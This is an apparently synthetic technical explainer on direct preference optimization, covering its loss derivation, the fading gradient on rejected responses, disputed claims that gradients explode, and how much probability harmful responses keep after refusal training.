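# Vanishing gradients and likelihood displacement in direct preference optimization

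## What does direct preference optimization train a model to do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgments, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. DPO requires neither step. Developers still use DPO. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese and English models that their developers aligned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on example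 answers) followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization has two side effects that matter when training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Its push against the worse response weakens as training separates the pair, and the better response often loses probability too. Both effects result from the form of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), which has a fairly short derivation.

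### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set out:

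π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π is the model, x is the prompt and y is the response. The product of token probabilities quickly becomes tiny as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, here 100 × log 0.5 = −69.3, which is easier to compute with and to compare. The unit is the nat, and a fall of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.72.

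Almost any particular long response is improbable, so its raw probability is a poor measure of what training has done. DPO therefore compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, usually the model from which training starts. It uses log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which is how many nats higher or lower the log-probability of a response y is under π than under π_ref.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, a chosen response y_w (for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (for "loser"). Developers can sample both responses from the model and have people or another AI system pick the better one, or they can take pairs from an existing data set.

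As a toy example, suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and the model can give only three responses: a refusal R, a harmful answer H and a second harmful answer P. The reference model gives R a probability of 0.6, H 0.3 and P 0.1. The data contain one pair for this prompt, with R chosen and H rejected. P does not appear in the data. Most responses don't, because a real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of them and a preference data set contains hardly any.

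### From human choices to a reward

The derivation starts with an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and supposes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x,y₁) / (e^r(x,y₁) + e^r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing.

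Given a reward, RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

(average reward of the model's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the trained model for departing from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses that the trained model itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β converts the divergence from nats into reward, and a smaller β allows larger departures. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and the trained model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

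This maximization has an exact solution. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average and divide by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(x,y)/β. Now define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the normalizer, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the quantity to minimize equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The model in training has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is π* itself.

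*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the toy example, let R have a reward of 0.1, let the harmful answers H and P have a reward of 0, and let β = 0.1. The update multiplies R's reference probability by e, so the weights of R, H and P are 1.631, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 2.031. Dividing by this sum gives the optimal model's probabilities, which are 0.803 for R, 0.148 for H and 0.049 for P. The probabilities of H and P shrink by the same factor because their rewards are equal.

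### The loss

For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by using the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which DPO treats the model as assigning to a response. The second term depends only on the prompt. In the toy example, R has an implicit reward of 0.029 and β · log Z is 0.071, which add up to the reward of 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the second term, which is hard to compute, cancels. The remaining expression uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

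DPO then replaces π* with the model in training and asks it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Three definitions express the result:

- the log-ratio gap, h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)], in nats, which measures how far training has separated the pair;
- the margin, m = βh, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one;
- the loss for one pair, −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

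In theory, the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in the implicit form after adding a constant for each prompt, and these constants do not affect Bradley–Terry preference probabilities. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and RLHF has found the best-fitting reward. This result does not describe how training proceeds on a limited number of preference pairs.

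When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are initially zero for every pair in any data set. So h = 0, m = 0, σ(0) = 1/2, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. In the toy example, the refusal is already twice as probable as H, but this doesn't lower the initial loss, because the loss depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed from the reference model's.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task. The smaller value permits much larger changes in the odds. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 nats, which would raise the odds of R against H from 2 to 1 to about 44,000 to 1. At β = 0.5, the same margin requires a gap of only 2 nats, which would raise them to about 15 to 1.

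### Only the difference counts

The loss has no separate term for the probability of the chosen response. Both models below have separated R from H by exactly 1 nat.

| | R (chosen) | H (rejected) | P (absent) | h | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.803 | 0.148 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Model B | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.645 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |

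Model A is the optimum worked out above, and it refuses four times in five. Model B refuses less than a third of the time and usually gives the harmful answer P. The two models have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gap between R and H. In model B, R lost half its probability, but H lost a larger share. Razin and colleagues also observe that minimizing any of a family of preference losses requires a wider gap, which can happen even as the chosen response becomes less likely. The KL penalty in the original objective covered every response the model could give, including P, but the DPO loss on this pair has no separate term for P.

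### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much. Suppose a second prompt asks for a summary, and the rejected response is accurate but has one clumsy sentence. The clumsy summary gets the same label as the dangerous answer in the pair of R and H. The loss for this pair also starts at 0.693 and falls along the same curve as h grows. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength".

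*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two reasons why the rate at which people agree doesn't reliably measure how strongly they prefer a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is 4.6 if 99 raters in 100 choose the first response, and 0.2 if 55 in 100 do. But nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, so agreement is equally high in both cases although the stakes are very different. The second reason is that real data sets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

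Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that receives only better-or-worse labels can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and candidate models. Such labels leave out how much better a response is. For example, one model might correct a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer, while another improves the style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins would favour the second model by two to one. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice. But trade-offs between prompts do occur. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked on 100 validation examples, 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

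People can supply the missing information with fairly little extra effort. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for the better response, over more than 25,000 comparisons, and the labelers reported that each comparison took roughly 6–10% longer. Training on these amounts cut the error in predicting held-out amounts by about 56% compared with ordinary DPO. The test somewhat favours this method, because the ordinary DPO model saw no such amounts in training, and the labelers never actually paid. Still, the amounts contained information that the plain labels lacked.

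Pooling comparisons from different raters makes the loss of information about preference strength worse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of a population slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the alternative), while the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The offensive response has an average reward of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, but DPO still favours it because raters choose it in most comparisons.

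A preference label also does not show that safety had anything to do with the choice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences between medical answers with their own safety ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. It scored strictly lower in only 4.0%, so most of these cases were ties, and a tie between two harmless answers does no damage. But a training set built from such labels would still mix pairs that teach safety with pairs that teach something else, and the labels would not distinguish between them.

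Developers can restore some of the information about how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) changes the loss to do this, and Khorasani and colleagues subtract a larger amount from the margin when annotators reported a stronger preference. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, their variant won 21.6% of comparisons against 16.4% for DPO, after a correction for length. However, the variant also normalizes for response length and for uncertainty about the prompt, and the benchmark does not measure refusals. A cruder method is to repeat the most important examples. The LLM-jp developers did this in their supervised stage, where they included a small set of safety instructions sixteen times.

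## Why does the push against a rejected response fade?

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The size of DPO's push against a rejected response therefore depends on the size of this gradient.

### The gradient

The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its derivative with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). The margin is βh. The reference model never changes, so the gradient of the log-ratio gap is ∇h = ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). Multiplying these together by the chain rule gives the expression that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

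∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The expression in brackets sets the direction of the step, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its two terms always have equal and opposite coefficients.

The factor σ(−m) is the example weight. It equals the probability, according to the Bradley–Terry model and the current implicit rewards, that a rater would pick the rejected response. If the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, the weight is above 0.5 and can approach 1. If they put it in the right order by a wide margin, the weight is close to 0. (The appendix to the DPO paper prints the argument of σ with its sign reversed, which would give the most weight to the pairs that the model already separates best. The version in the main text is correct.)

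The coefficient β appears twice in the expression β · σ(−m), once in front and once inside m = βh. A larger β therefore makes the push stronger at the start of training but makes it fade faster as the gap h grows. At the start, β = 0.5 gives a push five times as strong as β = 0.1. At a gap of 10 nats, β = 0.5 gives a margin of 5 and a product of 0.0033, while β = 0.1 gives a margin of 1 and a product of 0.027, eight times as large.

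In the toy example, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for each of R, H and P. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all three. Suppose training can adjust the logits directly. The sum cancels in log π(R) − log π(H), leaving R's logit minus H's logit, so ∇h is +1 for R, −1 for H and 0 for P. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the first step raises R's logit by 0.05 times the learning rate (which sets the step size) and lowers H's by the same amount. P's logit does not change.

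### How quickly the weight falls

| Margin m | Example weight σ(−m) | Gap h at β = 0.1 (nats) | Gap h at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 100 | 20 |

Once the margin m exceeds about 3, the weight is close to e^(−m), so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.72 with each further unit of margin but never reaches zero.

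To see how this slows training, imagine infinitely small steps, an idealization known as gradient flow, and let t be the training time (learning rate times number of steps). The parameters then move at the rate β · σ(−m) · ∇h, and the margin grows at the rate

dm/dt = β² · σ(−m) · ‖∇h‖²,

where ‖∇h‖² is the squared norm of ∇h, the sum of its squared entries. If this is a constant K, then (1 + e^m) dm = β²K dt, and integrating from m = 0 gives

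m + e^m = 1 + β²Kt.

When the margin m is large, the exponential term dominates and m ≈ log(β²Kt). Training ten times as long then adds only log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the margin. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 takes about 144 times as long as raising it from 0 to 5. In the toy example, K is exactly 2 because the entries of ∇h are 1, −1 and 0. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the margin reaches 5 after about 7,600 steps and 10 after about 1.1 million.

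The push fades, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, objects that this contradicts the theory behind DPO, in which the best gap for a pair is finite and equal to the reward difference divided by β. In the toy example that gap is 1 nat. When training on the single label passes this gap, the example weight is still 0.475, only slightly lower than at the start.

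Tan's objection depends on each pair having one label. If many raters judge the same pair and a fraction p of them choose y_w, the opposing labels push the margin m in opposite directions, and the pushes balance where σ(m) = p. If 99 of 100 raters choose y_w, the margin settles at 4.6. But Whitfill and Slocum noted that real data sets typically contain one comparison per pair, and the objection holds for such data.

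### What the constant leaves out

Assuming a constant K is reasonable near the start of training. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, analyse DPO with a linearized model, in which each response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only their coefficients. The gap is the sum of the differences between the two responses' features, each multiplied by its coefficient, so ∇h never changes. In a real network the features also change during training, so ‖∇h‖² can rise or fall. ‖∇h‖² also differs between pairs from the start. Two responses that differ in one word have nearly the same gradient, so ∇h is small and the pair separates slowly, whatever its weight.

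The formula also leaves out interactions between pairs. In the linearized model, a step on one pair changes the margin of every other pair in proportion to how well their feature differences align. A well-separated pair can therefore keep gaining margin from training on similar pairs. It can also lose margin when training on other pairs reduces it, and its weight then rises again. This makes the weight partly self-correcting, but only for pairs that remain in the training data.

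Most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its gradient's size. If every pair's weight shrinks by the same factor, Adam largely cancels the shrinkage and the steps stay about as large as before. If the weights shrink by different factors, Adam does not restore the balance between pairs, because it rescales only their combined gradient. So the logarithmic law is better read as a description of the loss than as a forecast of how many steps a real run will take.

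One long training run gives a rough idea of what happens in practice. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, for ten passes (epochs) over its preference data. They tracked the difference between the model's two highest token logits on factual questions. This difference is not the DPO margin, but they argue that it grows because DPO keeps pushing the margin up. It was 3.61 after the first epoch, 3.75 after the second, 4.12 after the fifth and 4.51 after the tenth. If growth were logarithmic, the difference would have risen as much between epochs 5 and 10 as between epochs 1 and 2, but it rose by 0.39 and 0.14 respectively. Growth did slow, from 0.14 in the second epoch to an average of about 0.08 per epoch over the last five, but less than the simple law predicts for m.

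The same experiment shows that weak late pushes can still reduce accuracy. Over the ten epochs, accuracy on 22,267 factual questions fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that removes a pair's gradient once its margin reaches a ceiling. The ceiling was at most 3.8, where the example weight is only 0.022, and it was lower when the reference model was uncertain. With the ceiling, accuracy was still 47.6% after ten epochs. After one epoch, the two versions were equally accurate. According to *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025), DPO training in practice typically lasts one epoch, so most runs probably stop before the late pushes have much cumulative effect.

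### Why DPO includes the weight

The fading push may be a drawback for safety training, but Rafailov and colleagues tried removing the weight that causes it and reported that the language model could degenerate. The formula suggests this is because fixing the weight at 1 makes the loss for a pair −m, which has no lower bound. The margin then grows at the constant rate β²K and reaches 10 in about 1/2,200 of the time that DPO needs. Training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making a single rejected response less probable, even if the model already almost never gives it, and these updates disturb parameters that every other response uses.

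Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a related method that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a fixed coefficient on the second term. The task was to write film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Unlikelihood training did not match DPO's reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model with any of the four coefficients tested. Both results support a weight that falls as the gap between the two responses grows, but neither shows that the weight must follow the logistic function. Other losses reduce the push differently. In identity preference optimization, for example, the push reaches zero at a finite gap and then reverses.

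The gradient for a batch is the average of the pairs' gradients, so the weights also affect how much each pair contributes to it. At the start every weight is 0.5, and the pairs' contributions differ only through ∇h. Later, pairs that the model has not yet separated have a larger share of the total weight. In a batch of 64 pairs where 63 have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of 0, that last pair has 54% of the total weight.

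For most purposes this is a sensible use of limited training, but the weight depends only on the margin, not on how much a pair matters. If the earlier pair of a refusal and a dangerous answer reaches a margin of 5 while the pair of summaries is still at 0, the summary pair gets 75 times the weight, although the dangerous answer matters far more. The weight is even less helpful when a label is wrong. If the model gives a mislabelled pair a margin of −4, it firmly favours the response that really is better, and training pushes it in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.982, close to the maximum of 1.

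The direction of the push also matters, and the weight doesn't affect it. Cai and colleagues tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model to write code, keeping the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changing only the source of the rejected responses. When the rejected responses came from a 1-billion-parameter model instead of a 14-billion-parameter one, the share of solutions that passed the tests rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. All the runs began with an example weight of 0.5 on every pair, so they initially differed only in ∇h.

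### Does the gradient vanish or explode?

Several papers claim that the push grows instead of fading. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) conclude that the gradient on a rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) make the same claim in *InfoPO*, as do Lv and colleagues and Tan. All four papers use this claim to explain why DPO training goes wrong and to argue for a different loss or an added regularizer.

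Their algebra starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability π(y_l) itself, which is

β · σ(−m) / π(y_l).

If the chosen response keeps its probability while π(y_l) falls, the weight σ(−m) eventually shrinks in proportion to π(y_l)^β. The derivative with respect to π(y_l) divides this weight by π(y_l), so it scales as π(y_l)^(β−1), which goes to infinity whenever β is below 1. The derivative with respect to the logits doesn't have this division, so it shrinks as π(y_l)^β. The table shows both derivatives for the toy example at β = 0.1, with R held at 0.6 and P gaining whatever H loses.

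| Probability of H | Margin m | Derivative with respect to H's probability | Derivative with respect to H's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.050 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.15 | 8,000 | 0.024 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.30 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 0.0091 |
| 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.61 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00099 |

Both columns are correct. The third column is very large because it gives the effect per unit of probability, and a whole unit is a huge change for a response whose probability is 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

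Parameter updates follow the last column. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, by changing the parameters that determine the logits, and a small probability responds only slightly to a change in its logit. In symbols, ∇π(y_l) = π(y_l) · ∇log π(y_l). When the chain rule multiplies this gradient by the exploding derivative, the factor π(y_l) cancels the division by π(y_l), leaving β · σ(−m) · ∇log π(y_l), the term in the original gradient.

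A low probability does not by itself make the remaining factor, ∇log π(y_l), grow enough to compensate. For a token with probability q, the derivative of its log-probability is 1 − q with respect to its own logit and −p with respect to the logit of any other token with probability p. The vector of these derivatives has norm at most √2, however small q becomes. ∇log π(y_l) can still be large, because a long response adds up many such terms and backpropagation may amplify them. But it has no term that grows as 1/π(y_l), while the weight falls exponentially with the margin, so the push against y_l vanishes unless the network's logits become extraordinarily sensitive to its parameters.

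Xiao and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the parameters in terms of ∇π(y_l)/π(y_l). They infer that the norm becomes extremely large because the denominator is small, but overlook that the numerator shrinks equally fast. They also leave the example weight, which multiplies this ratio, out of their inference.

Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen and rejected responses each began with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it as responses outside the training pairs gained. Meanwhile, the derivative with respect to the rejected probability rose sharply. That rise follows from the algebra however the parameters change, so it isn't evidence that the updates became unstable. The later fall in the chosen responses' probability has a different explanation,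 which lies in the parameters that the responses share.

When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with different starting probabilities, the chosen and rejected responses fell together if the rejected ones were very improbable, and DPO converged smoothly if both were moderately probable. This is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because when training starts from the reference model, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5 however improbable the rejected response is. If each response had its own adjustable logit, as in the toy example, the first update would be the same size in both cases. The rarity of the rejected response must therefore act through the rest of the network. Lv and colleagues argue that the gradient on the chosen response vanishes while the gradient on the rejected one takes over, but the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are −βσ(−m)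 and +βσ(−m), which fade together.

They also measured the variance of gradients with respect to actual network weights, and found it was lower for the type of objective their own loss is based on. They measured this on a small network that estimates how strongly two random numbers depend on each other, so the result is weak evidence about DPO on a language model.

If a diverging derivative with respect to π(y_l) caused the trouble, the losses proposed to replace DPO's should not have one. Lv and colleagues prove that the derivative of their loss, mutual information optimization (MIO), also goes to infinity, and they present this as an advantage because it keeps suppressing rejected responses. For β below 1, it diverges at the same rate as DPO's. The derivative of the pairwise term in Tan's loss, stable preference optimization (SPO), also diverges for β below 1, slightly faster than DPO's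 because of an additional factor of h. Tan claims that SPO's gradient goes to zero because an exponential, e^(−βh), decays much faster than 1/π(y_l) grows, but h contains −log π(y_l), so the exponential shrinks only in proportion to π(y_l)^β.

These losses may still have advantages. SPO's pairwise term has its minimum at a gap of 1/β, so it stops pushing the two responses apart at that gap, and MIO has a separate term for the chosen response. Tan reports that a GPT-4 judge preferred SPO's answers to DPO's in 56.5% of comparisons for one model and 53.7% for another. These win rates could be due to the finite target or to another difference between the losses, and they do not measure whether DPO's gradients exploded.

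A result from Cai and colleagues, however, suggests that improbable rejected responses don't destabilize training. For their 14-billion-parameter model, they sampled a pool of incorrect programs from each source and selected rejected responses that were either more or less probable under the reference model, after adjusting for length. Training on the less probable responses gave better results for every source. For one source, the pass rate was 63.14% with the less probable responses and 61.88% with the more probable ones. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the quality of the final model rather than the size of its gradients, but it is hard to reconcile with exploding gradients.

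The remaining complaint is that DPO's push fades slowly when β is small. In the toy example at β = 0.1, cutting H's probability to a hundredth of its reference value, with R unchanged, lowers the example weight only from 0.5 to 0.39. InfoPO's loss for the rejected response is π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l), and its push on log π(y_l) equals the same ratio, so it would have fallen from 1 to 0.01. InfoPO is more conservative towards rejected responses, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, because its push vanishes sooner than DPO's.

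## How much probability does a rejected harmful response keep?

A pair's example weight can become tiny while the rejected response is still fairly probable, or only long after that response has become too improbable to matter. The margin, β and the reference model determine which of these happens for the exact text in the training data, but not how often the model gives other harmful answers, and there is less evidence about that.

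### From the margin to a probability

The log-ratio gap is h = m/β. Writing h out in full and moving the reference model's terms to one side gives

log[π(y_l)/π(y_w)] = log[π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] − m/β,

and exponentiating both sides gives

π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] · e^(−m/β).

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's ratio of rejected to chosen by e^(−m/β). The example weight carries the same information as the margin. If w = σ(−m) is the weight, then w/(1−w) = e^(−m), so

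π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] · (w/(1−w))^(1/β).

The chosen response has a probability of at most 1, so the ratio is also an upper limit on the probability of the rejected response. In the toy example the reference ratio of H to R is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the formula gives these values:

| Example weight w | H/R at β = 0.1 | H/R at β = 0.5 | H/R at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
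| 0.4 | 0.0087 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0062 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0051 |

At β = 0.1, the ratio has already fallen by a factor of 58 when the weight is 0.4, barely below its starting value. By the time the weight reaches 0.01, H has practically disappeared. At β = 1, a weight of 0.01 still leaves one H for every 200 refusals. So at the small values of β that developers often use, a faded gradient means that little probability remains on that exact text.

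### What complete training would leave

If the rewards are finite, the optimal model gives some probability to every response that the reference model does. This follows from the formula for π*, which multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. The cause is the shape of the KL penalty. A response y contributes β · π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to the penalty, and the slope of this term goes to minus infinity as π(y) approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto a response that has none therefore reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward, however bad the response is. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, extend this to a broad family of penalties and connect the infinite slope at zero to optimal models that give every response some probability.

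That probability can still be very small. Suppose a developer wants the optimal model to give H at most a millionth as often as R. At β = 0.1, this takes a reward difference of 1.31, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 79% of raters choose R. At β = 1, it takes a difference of 13.1, and all but about two raters in a million would have to choose R. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the general relation that if a share α of raters choose y_w, the optimal ratio of chosen to rejected probability is the reference ratio times (α/(1−α))^(1/β). This is the reciprocal of the earlier formula, with w = 1 − α.

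If every rater chooses R, then α = 1 and the ratio is infinite. The Bradley–Terry model can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward difference, so Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of exactly zero. This holds for any value of β, the strength of the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference model.

Few preferences are unanimous, but a pair with a single label always shows a 100% preference. Azar and colleagues consider a response that 80% of raters prefer. With only a few labels, the data may well show a preference of 100%, and the optimal probability of the rejected response is then zero. In the toy example at β = 1, a true majority of 80% for R should leave H/R at 0.125, while a single label for R sends it to zero. With three raters, all three would choose R 51% of the time, so the optimum would still be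 zero in about half of such cases.

The developer may want a dangerous answer to have zero probability, but the same limit applies to the accurate summary with one clumsy sentence, which also lost its only comparison.

According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less prone to this problem in practice because developers regularize the separate reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit one-sided labels exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Stopping training early partly replaces it, and the same researchers designed identity preference optimization to give pairs with one-sided labels a finite target.

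In practice, training always stops with the rejected response's probability somewhere between its reference value and zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO on Pythia-410M, a small language model, lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90. The model was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two figures imply a gap of 14.45 nats, enough to divide the ratio of rejected to chosen probability by about 1.9 million. At β = 0.1, that gap gives a margin of only 1.4 and a weight of 0.19, so the gradient would still have been more than a third of its initial strength.

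Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained for much longer, running 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from the same data. In GPT-2 Medium, the log-probability of rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, and that of chosen responses from −247.2 to −308.3, so the gap widened by 116.9 nats. Hardly anyone trains for 1,000 epochs, so this run mainly indicates how far the log-probabilities can fall.

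Such figures can hide large differences between pairs. In an experiment with 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato also added up each pair's example weight over training. After one epoch, the tenth of pairs with the largest totals held about 11% of the accumulated weight, close to an equal share. After 1,000 epochs, they held 40–44%, because most pairs had separated and stopped contributing to the updates, while a minority stayed hard to separate and continued to affect them.

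### A head start in the reference model

The margin measures change since the reference model, so a large margin does not guarantee that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the rejected response starts 60 nats ahead. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means that training has shifted the difference by 50 nats in favor of the chosen response. The rejected response still leads by 10 nats, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable, even though the example's weight in the gradient has dropped to 0.0067.

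Chen and colleagues calculate that if the rejected response starts c nats ahead, the model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313 to reverse a lead of 10 nats, and to 0.0025 to reverse a lead of 60 nats. Under the idealized law of logarithmic growth, the second target takes about 150 times as long to reach as the first.

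Chen and colleagues also measured how often this matters. They used ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common preference data sets. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, four well-known models scored 40–42%, including two trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B. Perfect optimization would have given median scores of 93–99% over the values of β they considered.

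A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on the HH-RLHF data kept most of its ranking errors. By the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs among the 1,000 training pairs tracked. The loss fell mostly because the margin between responses widened in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Low ranking accuracy overstates the safety problem because much of it comes from length. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, and in general preference data the chosen response is usually the longer one. After Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the same four models scored 53–54%. In refusal training, length often favors the chosen response, because a refusal can be one sentence while the harmful answer runs to a page. The refusal would then start out more probable than the harmful answer.

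A harmful text can also be more likely than a particular refusal and still be very unlikely. If the refusal in the data has a log-probability of −80 and the harmful text has −70, the model ranks the pair wrongly, yet the harmful text has a probability of only 4 × 10⁻³¹. The model may refuse nearly every time, with different wording. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During their training runs, it rose together with the win rate (how often a judge preferred the model's answers), but only while the model stayed near its starting point. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell.

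### One text and the class of texts like it

The probability of a long response's exact text may matter little. In Sasaki and Sato's run, rejected responses started at a log-probability of −258.9, which is a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Even before DPO, nobody would ever have seen GPT-2 Medium write such a response in full. Training then reduced its probability to about 10⁻¹⁹⁰. This reduction can change what users see only if it carries over to other responses.

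Safety depends on the total probability of all harmful answers. An answer with 30 places where either of two words would do has about a billion variants with the same content. If they were all equally probable, reducing the probability of the rejected one to zero without affecting the others would lower their total probability by about a billionth.

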